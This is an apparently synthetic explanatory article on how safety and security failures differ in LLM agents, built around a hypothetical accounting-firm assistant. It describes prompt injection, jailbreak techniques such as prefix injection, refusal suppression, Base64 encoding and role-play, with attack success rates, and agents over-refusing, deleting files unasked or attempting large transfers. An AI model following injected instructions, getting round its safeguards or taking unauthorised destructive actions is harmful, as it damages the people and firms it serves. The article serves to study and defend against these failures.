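# Safety Failures and Security Failures in LLM Agents, and How Attackers Exploit the Conflict Between Helpfulness and Harmlessness

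## What an LLM agent is, and how it is trained and attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM that works on a task over several steps by calling tools such as email, a file store, a web browser or a command line. An agent can cause harm because it makes a mistake, because its user intends harm, or because an outsider has manipulated it. Researchers usually call the first a safety failure and the last a security failure, though they disagree about the exact boundary. Both often result from the same trained tendencies, especially the tendencies to follow instructions in text and to refuse what looks dangerous.

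### The agent loop

The software around a model turns it into an agent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the common name for this software, scaffolding, which includes the tools and the code that connects them to the model.

Suppose a small accounting firm has an office assistant that can read email, search the firm's files, send messages and delete client records. The firm is the *owner* because it set up the assistant, wrote its standing instructions and has authority over it. The *user* is a bookkeeper who gives the assistant its daily tasks. The *third parties* are everyone else who can get text to the assistant, including clients, suppliers and anyone who has the firm's email address. They supply content but have no authority. The assistant's *granted authority* is the set of actions that the owner or user has permitted for the current task, which is usually much narrower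 than what its tools allow. For example, a bookkeeper who asks for a summary of her inbox has not permitted the assistant to delete anything, even though it has a delete tool.

Suppose the bookkeeper wants a summary of this week's emails about one client's audit, sent to her manager. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that follows. The application passes the model the conversation so far: the owner's instructions (the *system prompt*), a description of each tool, and the bookkeeper's request. The model returns either a final answer or a structured request to call a tool. Here it requests an inbox search, which it cannot run itself. The application decides whether to run the search. If it does, it appends the emails to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then requests a call to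 the messaging tool, with the summary as the message. The application sends the message, appends a confirmation and returns the conversation to the model, which writes a closing reply to the bookkeeper.

The loop ends there, or at a limit the developer has set. Some developers set no effective limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how an agent can keep calling models and tools indefinitely if no effective limit covers the path that feeds results back into the next step.

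Larger agents do more on each pass through the loop. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) splits the loop into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Simple tool-calling agents skip some of these. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists four capabilities (perception, planning, memory and execution). The finer division is mostly useful for identifying exactly where an attack takes hold. Memory persists between sessions, so an email that the office assistant read on Monday can affect what it does on Friday.

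Shahriar and colleagues also grade agents by how much they may do without approval, from only making recommendations (Level 0) to completing whole tasks with little or no human intervention (Level 3). The grade measures authority rather than ability, so the same model could be at Level 0 or Level 3. The office assistant would be at Level 2 if the bookkeeper had to approve every deletion and at Level 3 if she did not. People who see the approval prompt often enough stop reading it, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue.

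### One stream of text

Inside the scaffolding, each message carries a role, such as system, user or tool, but the scaffolding joins the messages into a single string before the model processes them. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) ranks the contributors by privilege, with the developer's instructions at the top, the user's input below them and third-party content at the bottom. The model receives all three as tokens in one sequence, and the paper points out that nothing in current models enforces the ranking.

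*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a formal version. Let *s* be the trusted text and *u* the untrusted text. The model receives the two joined end to end, *x* = *s*‖*u*, and an embedding function *E* converts each token into a list of numbers:

*E*(*s*‖*u*) = (*E*(*x*₁), …, *E*(*x*ₙ))

A second function, *f*, maps that sequence to a probability for each possible action, where an action may be the next word or a tool call. The same *E* encodes all text, so the word "delete" gets the same numbers whether the firm or a stranger wrote it, with no label to show its source.

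Trained models don't treat all text alike, because developers train them to tell instructions from data and that training has some effect. It makes the right reading more probable, but the model still has to infer that reading from clues in the text. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) claims that any token can equally influence behaviour whatever its source. This is fair as a description of the architecture but goes too far as a description of trained models.

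Those clues are easy to fake. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used probes to measure which speaker a model internally assigns to a passage. The models relied more on how the passage sounded than on its label, so they represented a line on a web page written like a user's request much as they did a real one. The paper also tested an attack that inserted fabricated reasoning, in the style of the model's own, into prompts and tool results. It succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, on tests where the baseline was near zero. The degree of confusion, measured before the model generated any tokens, predicted which attacks would work. The office assistant receives the bookkeeper's request and a supplier's email in the same string, and only the model's trained judgement keeps them apart.

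### How developers make an assistant

Development starts with *pretraining*, in which developers feed a model billions of examples of text and other material over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The result is a base model, which continues text well but is not much use as an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

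OpenAI's remedy set the pattern for much of what followed. In the first step, *instruction tuning*, researchers trained the model to imitate good responses that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, they used *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher score, with the reward model supplying the score. Human raters preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The procedure is meant to make a model respond to instructions, and it is very good at making the model respond to anything phrased as one. This may be one reason why instructions from a stranger can influence the model.

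In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used the same method to train models for both *helpfulness*, which means doing what the user asks, and *harmlessness*, which means declining or limiting what would cause harm. To collect helpfulness data, crowdworkers gave the model ordinary writing and question-answering tasks and picked the better of two replies. To collect harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the worse of two. Models trained on both sets of preferences, which often conflict, helped with most requests and politely refused harmful ones. Models trained only on helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human feedback for helpfulness but took the harmlessness judgements from an AI model.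 Developers have since added other training stages, including reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers in mathematics and code.

In both of the 2022 projects, raters compared pieces of text. Neither project rewarded the model for avoiding harmful actions, such as deleting something it shouldn't. This may partly explain why refusal training carries over imperfectly to agents. Shahriar and colleagues cite a test in which attempts to get harmful behaviour from GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat, and 74% of the time when the same model operated a browser and the attacker simply asked. GPT-4o is now an old model, and we can infer little about current models from the size of that gap, but the test does show that a refusal rate measured in chat is not a reliable estimate of an agent's refusal rate.

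### The attacks, and how researchers count them

A *jailbreak* is a user input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. The bookkeeper jailbreaks the assistant if she gets it to write forged invoices by disguising the request.

A *prompt injection* is an input that makes the agent follow instructions its owner or user did not authorise. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two routes. In a *direct* injection, the user's own input overrides the system prompt, as when the bookkeeper types something that makes the assistant ignore the firm's rule against opening payroll files. This differs from a jailbreak because the rule comes from the owner and not from safety training, although the same trick may work for both.

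An *indirect* injection arrives in content that the agent reads. An assistant asked only to summarise an inbox might forward the client list because a supplier's email contained an instruction to do so. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chat service and on code-completion tools in *Not what you've signed up for*. At the time, most people assumed that a model's attacker would be the person typing to it. *Generative AI Models* (2024) warns that attackers can hide instructions from the user in characters that the model processes but the screen doesn't display.

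These attacks come from different people, and researchers study them under different *threat models*, or assumptions about who might attack, what they can do and what they want. Zhou and colleagues observe that jailbreak studies assume a malicious user and an honest provider, while injection studies assume a malicious third party and a benign user. A firm that deploys the office assistant has to defend against both kinds of attack.

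*Over-refusal* is the opposite fault, in which an agent declines a legitimate request because it looks dangerous. Suppose a firm is entitled to erase a former client's records, and the bookkeeper asks the assistant to delete them. The assistant over-refuses if it declines because of the word "delete". Bai and colleagues noticed in 2022 that too much emphasis on avoiding harm produces "safe" replies that do not address what the person needs.

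Papers on this subject often report two numbers. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal in a given test. If an attacker sends the office assistant 100 malicious emails and eight of them get it to leak the client list, the rate is 8%. The *task completion rate* is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finishes correctly. If the assistant correctly handles 90 of the bookkeeper's 100 ordinary requests, the rate is 90%.

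AgentDojo shows how researchers obtain these figures. One of its four simulated settings resembles the office assistant, with email, a calendar and a cloud drive. It has 40 user tasks and six attacker goals, and pairing each task with each goal gives 240 security cases (629 across all four settings). Ordinary code inspects the state of the simulated accounts to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

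Their own results, from 2024, are out of date. The models of the day completed fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attacker present, and attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports newer figures on the same tasks for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which completes 89.5% of them when not under attack. A fixed, pre-written attack succeeds against it in fewer than 10% of cases. Adding PIGuard, a filter against injections, reduced that attack's success rate to zero, but it also reduced task completion to 54.4%. Attacks that AutoDojo generated itself still succeeded in 8.2% of cases with the filter running.

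There are two lessons here for reading any such number. An attack success rate describes an agent paired with a particular attack, so a zero means only that those attempts failed. It also means little without the completion rate beside it, since an assistant that refused every request would never leak anything. (Nor is 8.2% the chance that any given malicious email works. It is a share of test cases, and some cases may be far easier to attack than others.)

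### When a model acts

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies the main difference between chat and agents as who does the harm. A chatbot's text causes harm only when a user acts on it, while an agent can do harm directly. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) similarly distinguishes informational failures, which a reader can notice and discard, from operational failures, which change something outside the conversation. This distinction is slightly too neat, because a bookkeeper may believe a wrong tax figure and file it. But she has a chance to check the figure first, and if an agent files it, no one has that chance unless the system was built to provide it.

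Some actions also cannot be undone. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes an instruction to make an archival copy of a single file and then permanently delete every file and folder in a documents directory. The jump in scope strongly suggested that something was wrong with the instruction, but Gemini 3 Flash carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. In another case, models attempted a $5 million transfer that failed only because the account held too little money. *AgentAbstain* calls this outcome "accidental safety". A test that checked only the final balance would have recorded it as good behaviour.

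Errors also build up. *Designing for Doubt* describes an agent that makes an unverified assumption at the second step and then bases every later step on it. The office assistant might confuse two clients with similar names, search the wrong folder, write to the wrong person and then delete the "duplicate" record, with each step looking reasonable given the one before. Even when errors are independent of each other, a longer task gives the agent more chances to make one. AgentDojo tasks need up to 18 tool calls, and an agent that got each call right 98% of the time would complete all 18 without an error only about 70% of the time.

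These failures can also happen without an attacker. Costa and colleagues, who study attacks, note that models misread users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy, and that the consequences can be similar. If the office assistant sends the client list to a stranger, the firm suffers the same leak whether a malicious email prompted the message or the assistant picked the wrong address.

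## What makes a failure one of safety or of security

Researchers classify a leak caused by a malicious email differently from one caused by a wrong address, but they disagree about the rule that separates them. Cisco (2025) notes in its AI risk framework that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define "AI safety" and "AI security" inconsistently. The definition affects which attacks a test includes, and sometimes whether an incident counts as a failure at all.

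### Three definitions

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety from security by what needs protection. Safety work tries to keep a system from harming the world around it, while security work tries to protect the system from malicious outsiders who would damage or exploit it. On this view, when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, that is a safety failure. Someone extracting private records from a model's training data is a security failure, whatever they do with the records.

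Qi and colleagues explain what protecting a system involves using three properties from information security. *Confidentiality* means that restricted information reaches only the people entitled to it. *Integrity* means that nobody manipulates how the system works or alters its data without permission. *Availability* means that authorised people can use the system when they need it. An attacker could target any of these in the accounting firm's assistant by getting it to reveal its standing instructions, getting it to change a client's record, or planting text that keeps it busy with pointless work.

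Qi and colleagues class jailbreaks and prompt injections mainly as attacks on integrity, because both stop a system from working as its developers intended. But they also cite an injection that made Amazon's Q assistant produce a link that sent the chat history to the attacker's server when the user clicked it. That attack breached confidentiality, so attacks that use the same technique can break different security properties.

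Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent instead. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as the property of remaining "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability despite adversaries. They count malicious insiders, such as employees, as adversaries.

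Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with two ways to check that a message has arrived intact. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message by a public rule. If noise on the line changes the message, the number no longer matches. But an attacker who changes the message can recalculate the number. To stop the attacker, the sender needs a message authentication code, which also depends on a secret key.

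The office assistant could have rough equivalents of both. It could delete a record only if the request includes the client's reference number, which would catch many mix-ups between clients with similar names. But an attacker who has seen one of the firm's invoices could include the number too. A confirmation from the bookkeeper's logged-in account would be much harder to fake.

Other researchers also divide failures by intent. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adopts Lin and colleagues' definitions. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which uses terms from NVIDIA, similarly puts bias, hallucination and harmful content under safety, and adversarial threats and misuse under security.

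The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines safety much more broadly, as "being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It defines security as resilience to "technical interference", such as cyberattacks and leaks of source code. Lin and colleagues had objected to the 2025 edition, in which safety included preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". The 2026 wording differs but still puts malicious use under safety.

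Lin and colleagues trace this broad usage to the mid-2000s, when "AI safety" mostly meant protecting humanity from hypothetical, extremely capable systems, and the distinction between accident and attack mattered little to that concern. As more kinds of harm became realistic, some researchers kept the old name for all of them. Qi and colleagues cite work that treats many security problems as part of safety, and a definition from the security community that makes safety part of security.

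Part of the disagreement is about whether the categories can overlap. Qi and colleagues say one incident can be both a safety failure and a security failure, since an attacker can break the system, which can then harm someone. Lin and colleagues also describe such incidents, but they want each risk assigned to a single category based on its origin.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Whether a failure is an accident or an attack also affects how researchers measure risk. Qi and colleagues describe two approaches in words, and both have a standard notation. In this notation, *θ* is everything about the assistant that its developers can adjust, and *x* is the circumstances of one run, including the request, the emails in the inbox and the state of the files. *L*(*θ*, *x*) is the resulting loss, which might be zero or might be the harm from a deleted record.

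Against accidents, developers usually try to minimise the average loss:

min over *θ* of E[*L*(*θ*, *x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*

*D* is the distribution of situations the assistant meets in ordinary use, and E is the average over that distribution, so rare situations count for very little.

Against attackers, they try to minimise the largest loss that an adversary can cause:

min over *θ* of max over *x* in *A* of *L*(*θ*, *x*)

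*A* is the set of circumstances that the attacker can bring about. This formula has no term for frequency, because the attacker chooses *x*.

Qi and colleagues give the example of a fault that happens by accident once in a million times but that an attacker can trigger every time. At 1,000 runs a day, the firm would see such a fault by accident about once every 1,000 days, and a month of trials would have only about a 3% chance of catching it. An attacker who knows the trigger and can get it into the inbox could cause one failure a day by sending one malicious email a day, which is 1,000 times the accidental rate.

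The two formulas can also lead a firm to fix different faults first. Suppose the rare fault costs $10,000, or an average of one cent per run. A second fault costs only $100 but occurs once in every 1,000 runs, for an average of ten cents per run. The second fault is ten times worse by average loss, but the first is 100 times worse if an attacker can trigger either one at will. A firm that expects only accidents should therefore fix the $100 fault first, while a firm facing a capable attacker should start with the $10,000 fault.

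Qi and colleagues point out that refusal training belongs to the first approach, because it reduces average loss on a fixed collection of harmful requests. A determined attacker writes a request that isn't in the collection. The training still reduces accidental harm, so Qi and colleagues reject the conclusion, which people sometimes draw, that it is worthless. They cite an earlier result on image classifiers, where a defence that attackers had learned to bypass still made the classifier considerably more robust to ordinary image corruption.

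They make a similar point about watermarks, which are hidden patterns that mark text or images as machine-made. Watermarks can help readers when nobody is trying to remove them, but a determined attacker can often strip them out, and perfect detection may be impossible in theory. A legislator who sees them work well in ordinary use could easily expect too much from them against an organised forger.

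For this reason, security researchers judge defences more harshly. One successful attack by someone who has adapted to a defence can discredit it, however many other attacks it stopped. Attack success rates for agents are a compromise, since researchers assume an adversary but average over whichever attacks they happened to try.

The match between safety and averages, or between security and worst cases, is only approximate. Some accidents do so much harm that a low average offers little reassurance. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20% on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. This is a large improvement by the first formula. But they argue that a company that could lose its patient database in a single incident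 needs to know whether certain actions can happen at all, which can't be determined from a lower average.

Lin and colleagues also classify the most extreme accidents, up to human extinction, as safety failures. No one can estimate from past data how often such events occur, so the average is not much use for them either.

The problem with worst-case reasoning is that someone has to decide what goes into *A*. If *A* includes an attacker who has the firm's administrator password, every design fails and the formula can't rank them. If it includes only the attacks in last year's test set, the worst case is hardly worse than the average. The threat model defines what *A* includes, so two teams with different threat models can in good faith reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

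### One deleted record, five causes

Suppose the office assistant permanently deletes a current client's record, which the firm needed to keep. The bookkeeper may have asked it to archive the record, and it misread the request. She may have been leaving on bad terms and, out of spite, told it to delete the record. A supplier's email may have contained an injected instruction to delete it. A stranger may have politely asked the assistant to delete it, without any trick. Or the bookkeeper may have asked it to "tidy up" the client's folder, meaning the old drafts, even though its delete tool could remove anything in the firm's files.

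Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a fourth definition in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. They argue that the field has no adequate account of what "secure" means for an agent, and they compare an agent to a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. A compiler has failed if the machine does something other than what the code specified. Similarly, they define a security violation as an execution that does not preserve the user's intent.

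None of these works discusses the deleted record, so the table applies their wording to it.

| Cause of the deletion | Qi and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misreads the task | Safety | Safety | Safety | Security |
| The bookkeeper wants to harm the firm | Safety, and also security if she defeats a guardrail | Security | Safety | No violation |
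| An email carries an injected instruction | Both | Security, with a safety failure as the result | Safety, and arguably security | Security |
| A stranger asks politely | Safety, with security doubtful | Depends on the stranger's motive | Safety | Security |
| A vague request meets an over-broad tool | Safety | Safety | Safety | Unclear |

The first three definitions agree about the misread task and the vague request. They come apart once another person's purpose is involved.

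The sources disagree most about the spiteful bookkeeper. Lin and colleagues would call her a malicious insider and the deletion a security failure. Under the 2026 glossary, the deletion is malicious misuse and therefore a safety failure. Qi and colleagues treat malicious use as a safety problem because it harms the world, and also as a security problem to the extent that the user has to get past a guardrail. If the assistant had no rule against the deletion and she simply asked for it, she may not have violated any property of the system.

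The firm owns the assistant and the records, and it never agreed to the deletion. Yet on a literal reading of Qu and colleagues' definition, nothing went wrong, because the assistant did exactly what its user wanted. This is a serious gap in any definition based only on the user's intent.

The injected email is ambiguous for a smaller reason. The 2026 report discusses prompt injection both as an attack on AI systems and, in its chapter on reliability, as a deliberately induced failure. Prompt injection fits "technical interference" reasonably well, although the attack may involve no technical work beyond writing a sentence.

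The polite stranger is the hardest case to classify by intent. The failure was one of safety if he sincerely believed he was entitled to have the record erased, but one of security if he wanted to sabotage the client's audit. The email, the assistant's behaviour and the firm's logs could be identical in both cases. An investigator might never learn his motive, and so might never be able to classify the incident.

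Qi and colleagues face a similar uncertainty, because their account of security assumes a malicious actor, but some people give a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. They acknowledge this grey area and mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that members of the public provoked into offensive posts in 2016.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, offer a better way to analyse the stranger's request. They observe that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it and what objective it serves. They then propose four properties:

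- *task alignment*, or pursuing only authorised objectives
- *action alignment*, or taking only actions that serve those objectives
- *source authorisation*, or carrying out commands only from authenticated sources
- *data isolation*, or keeping information within the limits of each party's privileges

The stranger's request violates source authorisation, whatever his motive, because he had no authority over the record. The misread request looks like a failure of action alignment. The spiteful bookkeeper was an authenticated source, but the firm had not authorised her objective, so her case is a failure of task alignment.

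This is more useful to the firm than either label, because each property suggests where to look for the fault. But it depends on somebody having stated who may authorise what, which is why the vague request is difficult. Although the bookkeeper had authority over the folder, she never said how far her request extended, and the tool set no limit.

Hong and colleagues doubt that the labels help much. They give the example of a rule that refunds above $50 require approval. An agent might break it because of an attacker or an honest mistake, so whether it is a safety rule or a security rule depends on which risk the reader has in mind. They think forcing each requirement into one category "obscures more than it clarifies". They still offer working definitions, and their example of a safety requirement, that a system should not delete files, would also have prevented the deletion that the injected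 email caused.

Intent still matters because it affects what happens next. If the assistant misread a request, it will probably make the same mistake at about the same rate until someone fixes it. If an attacker sent the email and it worked, the firm should expect more such emails, with the wording changed after the first fix. Lin and colleagues' distinction is therefore more helpful for choosing a response than for describing the damage.

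### How one kind of failure leads to the other

In the simplest sequence, a security failure comes first. Qi and colleagues describe a chain in which an adversary compromises some property of the system, and the system then behaves abnormally and harms people or things around it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a hijacked car that crashes. In the office, a supplier's email takes over the assistant, which deletes the record, and the client misses a filing deadline. The chain stops early if the firm restores the record from a backup before anyone needs it.

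Attackers can also target safety measures. Lin and colleagues note that an emergency shutdown mechanism needs protection from tampering, just as a building's fire-suppression system does. If a rule in the system prompt is the only thing that stops the assistant from deleting records, anyone who gets the model to ignore that rule also removes the firm's protection against accidents.

Conversely, an attacker can later exploit a behavioural flaw that causes failures without one. Lin and colleagues mention models that are too trusting or that check their inputs poorly. Suppose a client forwards an old email thread in which one colleague asked another to delete an outdated file. The office assistant, which has learned to respond to anything phrased as an instruction, deletes the firm's copy. Nobody intended the deletion, and the firm may dismiss it as a glitch. But a malicious client who hears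 about it learns that the assistant obeys instructions in forwarded text.

In other cases, both failures result from the same weakness, and neither causes the other. An overly broad delete tool makes both a misread request and an injected email more damaging. Blocking the attacker would prevent only the damage from the email, while limiting the tool would reduce both kinds. The usual rule is *least privilege*, which gives each component only the permissions its task needs. An assistant that could archive records but not delete them couldn't have destroyed the client's record for any of the five reasons in the table. It could still have archived the wrong record, but the firm could have restored it.

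An investigator can often tell these patterns apart by asking whether the harm would have happened without the attacker, and whether the attack would have worked if the agent had no flaw in ordinary use. The second question is harder to answer for language models than for most software, because the "flaw" may be the same readiness to follow instructions that makes the agent useful. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* notes that even when the underlying model is well aligned, unsafe behaviour can come from its tools, its memory or the way that steps follow one another. An investigator who tests only the model may therefore miss the cause.

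Lin and colleagues describe a cycle in which an attacker exploits a flaw, the developers patch it, and the patch introduces a different weakness. For example, the firm might respond to the forwarded thread by making the assistant stop work whenever an email mentions deletion. This measure would be meant to prevent accidental loss, but it would threaten availability, because an attacker could halt the bookkeeper's work by sending such emails.

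### When a jailbreak does no harm

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take a jailbreak that produces nothing dangerous, since a breach need not lead to harm. Critics often point to demonstrations in which a jailbroken model explains how to build a bomb. According to Qi and colleagues, they argue that the answers are inappropriate but too naive and impractical to pose a real hazard. A reader who cares only about real-world harm could reasonably conclude that little has gone wrong.

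Qi and colleagues reply that, from a security perspective, the guardrail is itself a critical property of the system. Developers built it to prevent certain outputs, so it has failed when an attacker gets past it, even if the output is useless. They add that studying the guardrail separately from the harm lets researchers learn how to protect it before models become capable enough for its failure to be dangerous.

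In 2024, they considered the hazards from jailbroken models moderate but expected them to grow. Later evidence mostly supports this view. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If a model might provide such help, the critics can no longer assume that a jailbreak will produce only useless answers.

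The critics could better argue that a guardrail can fail only if somebody has said what it is for. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 61% stated no requirements for the agent's behaviour. Another 24% gave only general goals, such as an instruction not to fulfil "anything unsafe", without explaining what counts as unsafe. If someone tricks the office assistant into writing a rude limerick about the tax authorities, we can't tell whether they have broken a security property unless there is a stated rule. A count of successful jailbreaks may also give the limerick the same weight as a forged invoice.

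Even people who care only about harm have a reason to record harmless jailbreaks. The 2026 report defines risk as the probability and severity of harm combined. Like a near miss in aviation, a harmless jailbreak is decent evidence about the probability of harm, though poor evidence about its severity. The failed $5 million transfer in *AgentAbstain* was also a near miss, although it involved no jailbreak.

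This matters more for agents than for chatbots. If the bookkeeper jailbreaks the assistant into deleting a record that the firm can restore, the result is harmless, but the same method might work on the payroll files. A tester who finds a harmless jailbreak should therefore use a simulated copy of the system to try it on the most damaging action the agent's tools allow.

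## How the conflict between helping and refusing makes jailbreaks possible

Jailbreaks exploit a conflict between two aims of a model's training. Developers reward the model for doing what people ask and for declining what would cause harm, but some requests make it impossible to do both. If the bookkeeper asks the office assistant for a forged invoice, it cannot give her a useful reply without causing harm. The model has to choose between the two aims based mostly on the text it is given, and in a jailbreak the attacker writes that text to make it comply.

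### Two aims, one score

In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained Anthropic's early assistants using one reward model that combined helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and gave each reply a single score. In principle, a harmful reply could still score well if it was very helpful, so nothing in the procedure made refusal an absolute rule.

Crowdworkers had picked out the worse reply to each harmful request, so the data also gave the model much more evidence about what to avoid than about what an excellent answer would look like. A flat refusal was probably an easy way to score well.

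### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

A year later, users online were sharing jailbreaks for models whose makers had trained them extensively against misuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

*Competing objectives* come from training one model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. An attacker can write a prompt for which the first two objectives strongly favour a reply that the third forbids. In *prefix injection*, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, harmless-looking opening. The model has learned not to refuse harmless instructions, so it writes the opening. Refusals rarely followed such openings in its pretraining text, so it goes on to answer the harmful question. *Refusal suppression* works in a similar way: the attacker sets style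 rules that exclude the words a refusal usually contains. Once the model has started on something other than a refusal, it is far more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly.

*Mismatched generalisation* occurs because pretraining covers a much broader range of text than safety training, so a model gains abilities that the safety examples don't cover. For example, GPT-4 learned to follow instructions written in Base64, which encodes any data as a string of ordinary letters and digits, but its safety training probably contained few or no harmful requests in that form. It therefore understood such a request without recognising it as one to refuse. Rare languages, ciphers, unusual output formats and long lists of unrelated instructions can cause the same failure.

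To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 attack methods (including controls) on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They took or adapted 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own adversarial testing, so the models' training had very likely addressed them. The researchers labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The table gives the share of requests that got an on-topic answer.

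| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the plain request) | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Most effective public role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Strongest combination against GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |
| At least one attack works | 100% | 100% |

Two controls support the competing-objectives explanation. When the researchers replaced the injected opening with a plain greeting, the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the rules in refusal suppression, so that the prompt encouraged apologies and caveats, the rate fell from 25% to zero. A longer or stranger prompt was therefore not enough. The researchers also ran the three strongest attacks on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 and 99% for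 Claude.

These models are old, and the scoring favored the attacker because any on-topic answer counted as a success, however poor. The researchers also had no access to the models' weights or training data, so their explanation remained a hypothesis with good indirect support.

Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and Claude refused every role-play attack in the test. It also refused a harmless question presented in the same role-play format, so the training made it somewhat less useful to legitimate users. The training left Claude open to other kinds of attack, which still got through on all 32 requests.

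### Why larger models did not settle it

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not protect models against these tricks, and they gave a different reason for each of the two failure modes.

For competing objectives, the trouble lies in what the training optimises. They pointed to the method that Ouyang and colleagues had published at OpenAI, which in simplified notation maximises

E[*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*))] + *γ* E[log *π*(*z*)]

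Here *x* is a prompt, *y* the reply, *r* the reward model's score and *π* the model in training. The term with *β* penalises replies to which the earlier model *π*₀ assigns low probability. The term with *γ* rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text, *z*. Developers include both terms because a model trained on reward alone can lose much of its fluency and general ability. But they also make the model trade safety against the behaviour it learned in pretraining, even during safety training. This trade-off remains when a bigger model is trained on the same formula.

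Scale can make mismatched generalisation worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in Base64, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 understood the requests and answered a third of them. Each new ability gives attackers another way to write a harmful request. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that can't read Base64 can't flag harmful requests written in it.

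Later evidence fits this fairly well. *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Base64 encoding alone succeeded only 3% of the time on GPT-5.2, compared with 34% in the 2023 test. The comparison is rough because the requests and scoring differ, but developers do seem to have largely closed that gap. The same encoded requests succeeded 78% of the time when the researchers placed them inside a programming task.

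### A toy model of the choice

A toy model makes the attacker's options easier to see. It is a simplification for illustration, and no one should take it as a description of what happens inside an LLM. Suppose the model complies with a request when

*H* > *w* × *D*

where *H* is the perceived value of helping, *D* is the perceived harm, and *w* is the weight that training has given to harm. *H* stands for everything that pulls towards compliance, including the mere momentum of a sentence that has begun agreeably. The numbers below are invented.

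| Request | *H* | *D* | Result if *w* = 2 | Result if *w* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice, asked for plainly | 4 | 3 | Refuses (4 < 6) | Refuses (4 < 12) |
| Same request, with the pull to help raised | 7 | 3 | Complies (7 > 6) | Refuses (7 < 12) |
| Same request, with the harm partly disguised | 4 | 1.5 | Complies (4 > 3) | Refuses (4 < 6) |
| Same request, with the harm almost hidden | 4 | 0.5 | Complies (4 > 1) | Complies (4 > 2) |
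| Legitimate deletion of a former client's record | 5 | 1.5 | Complies (5 > 3) | Refuses (5 < 6) |

The forged invoice is equally harmful in all four of its rows, because the attacker has changed only how the request looks. Prefix injection and refusal suppression mainly raise the first term, and encoding mainly lowers the second. Many real attacks do both, which may be why combined attacks worked so well in 2023.

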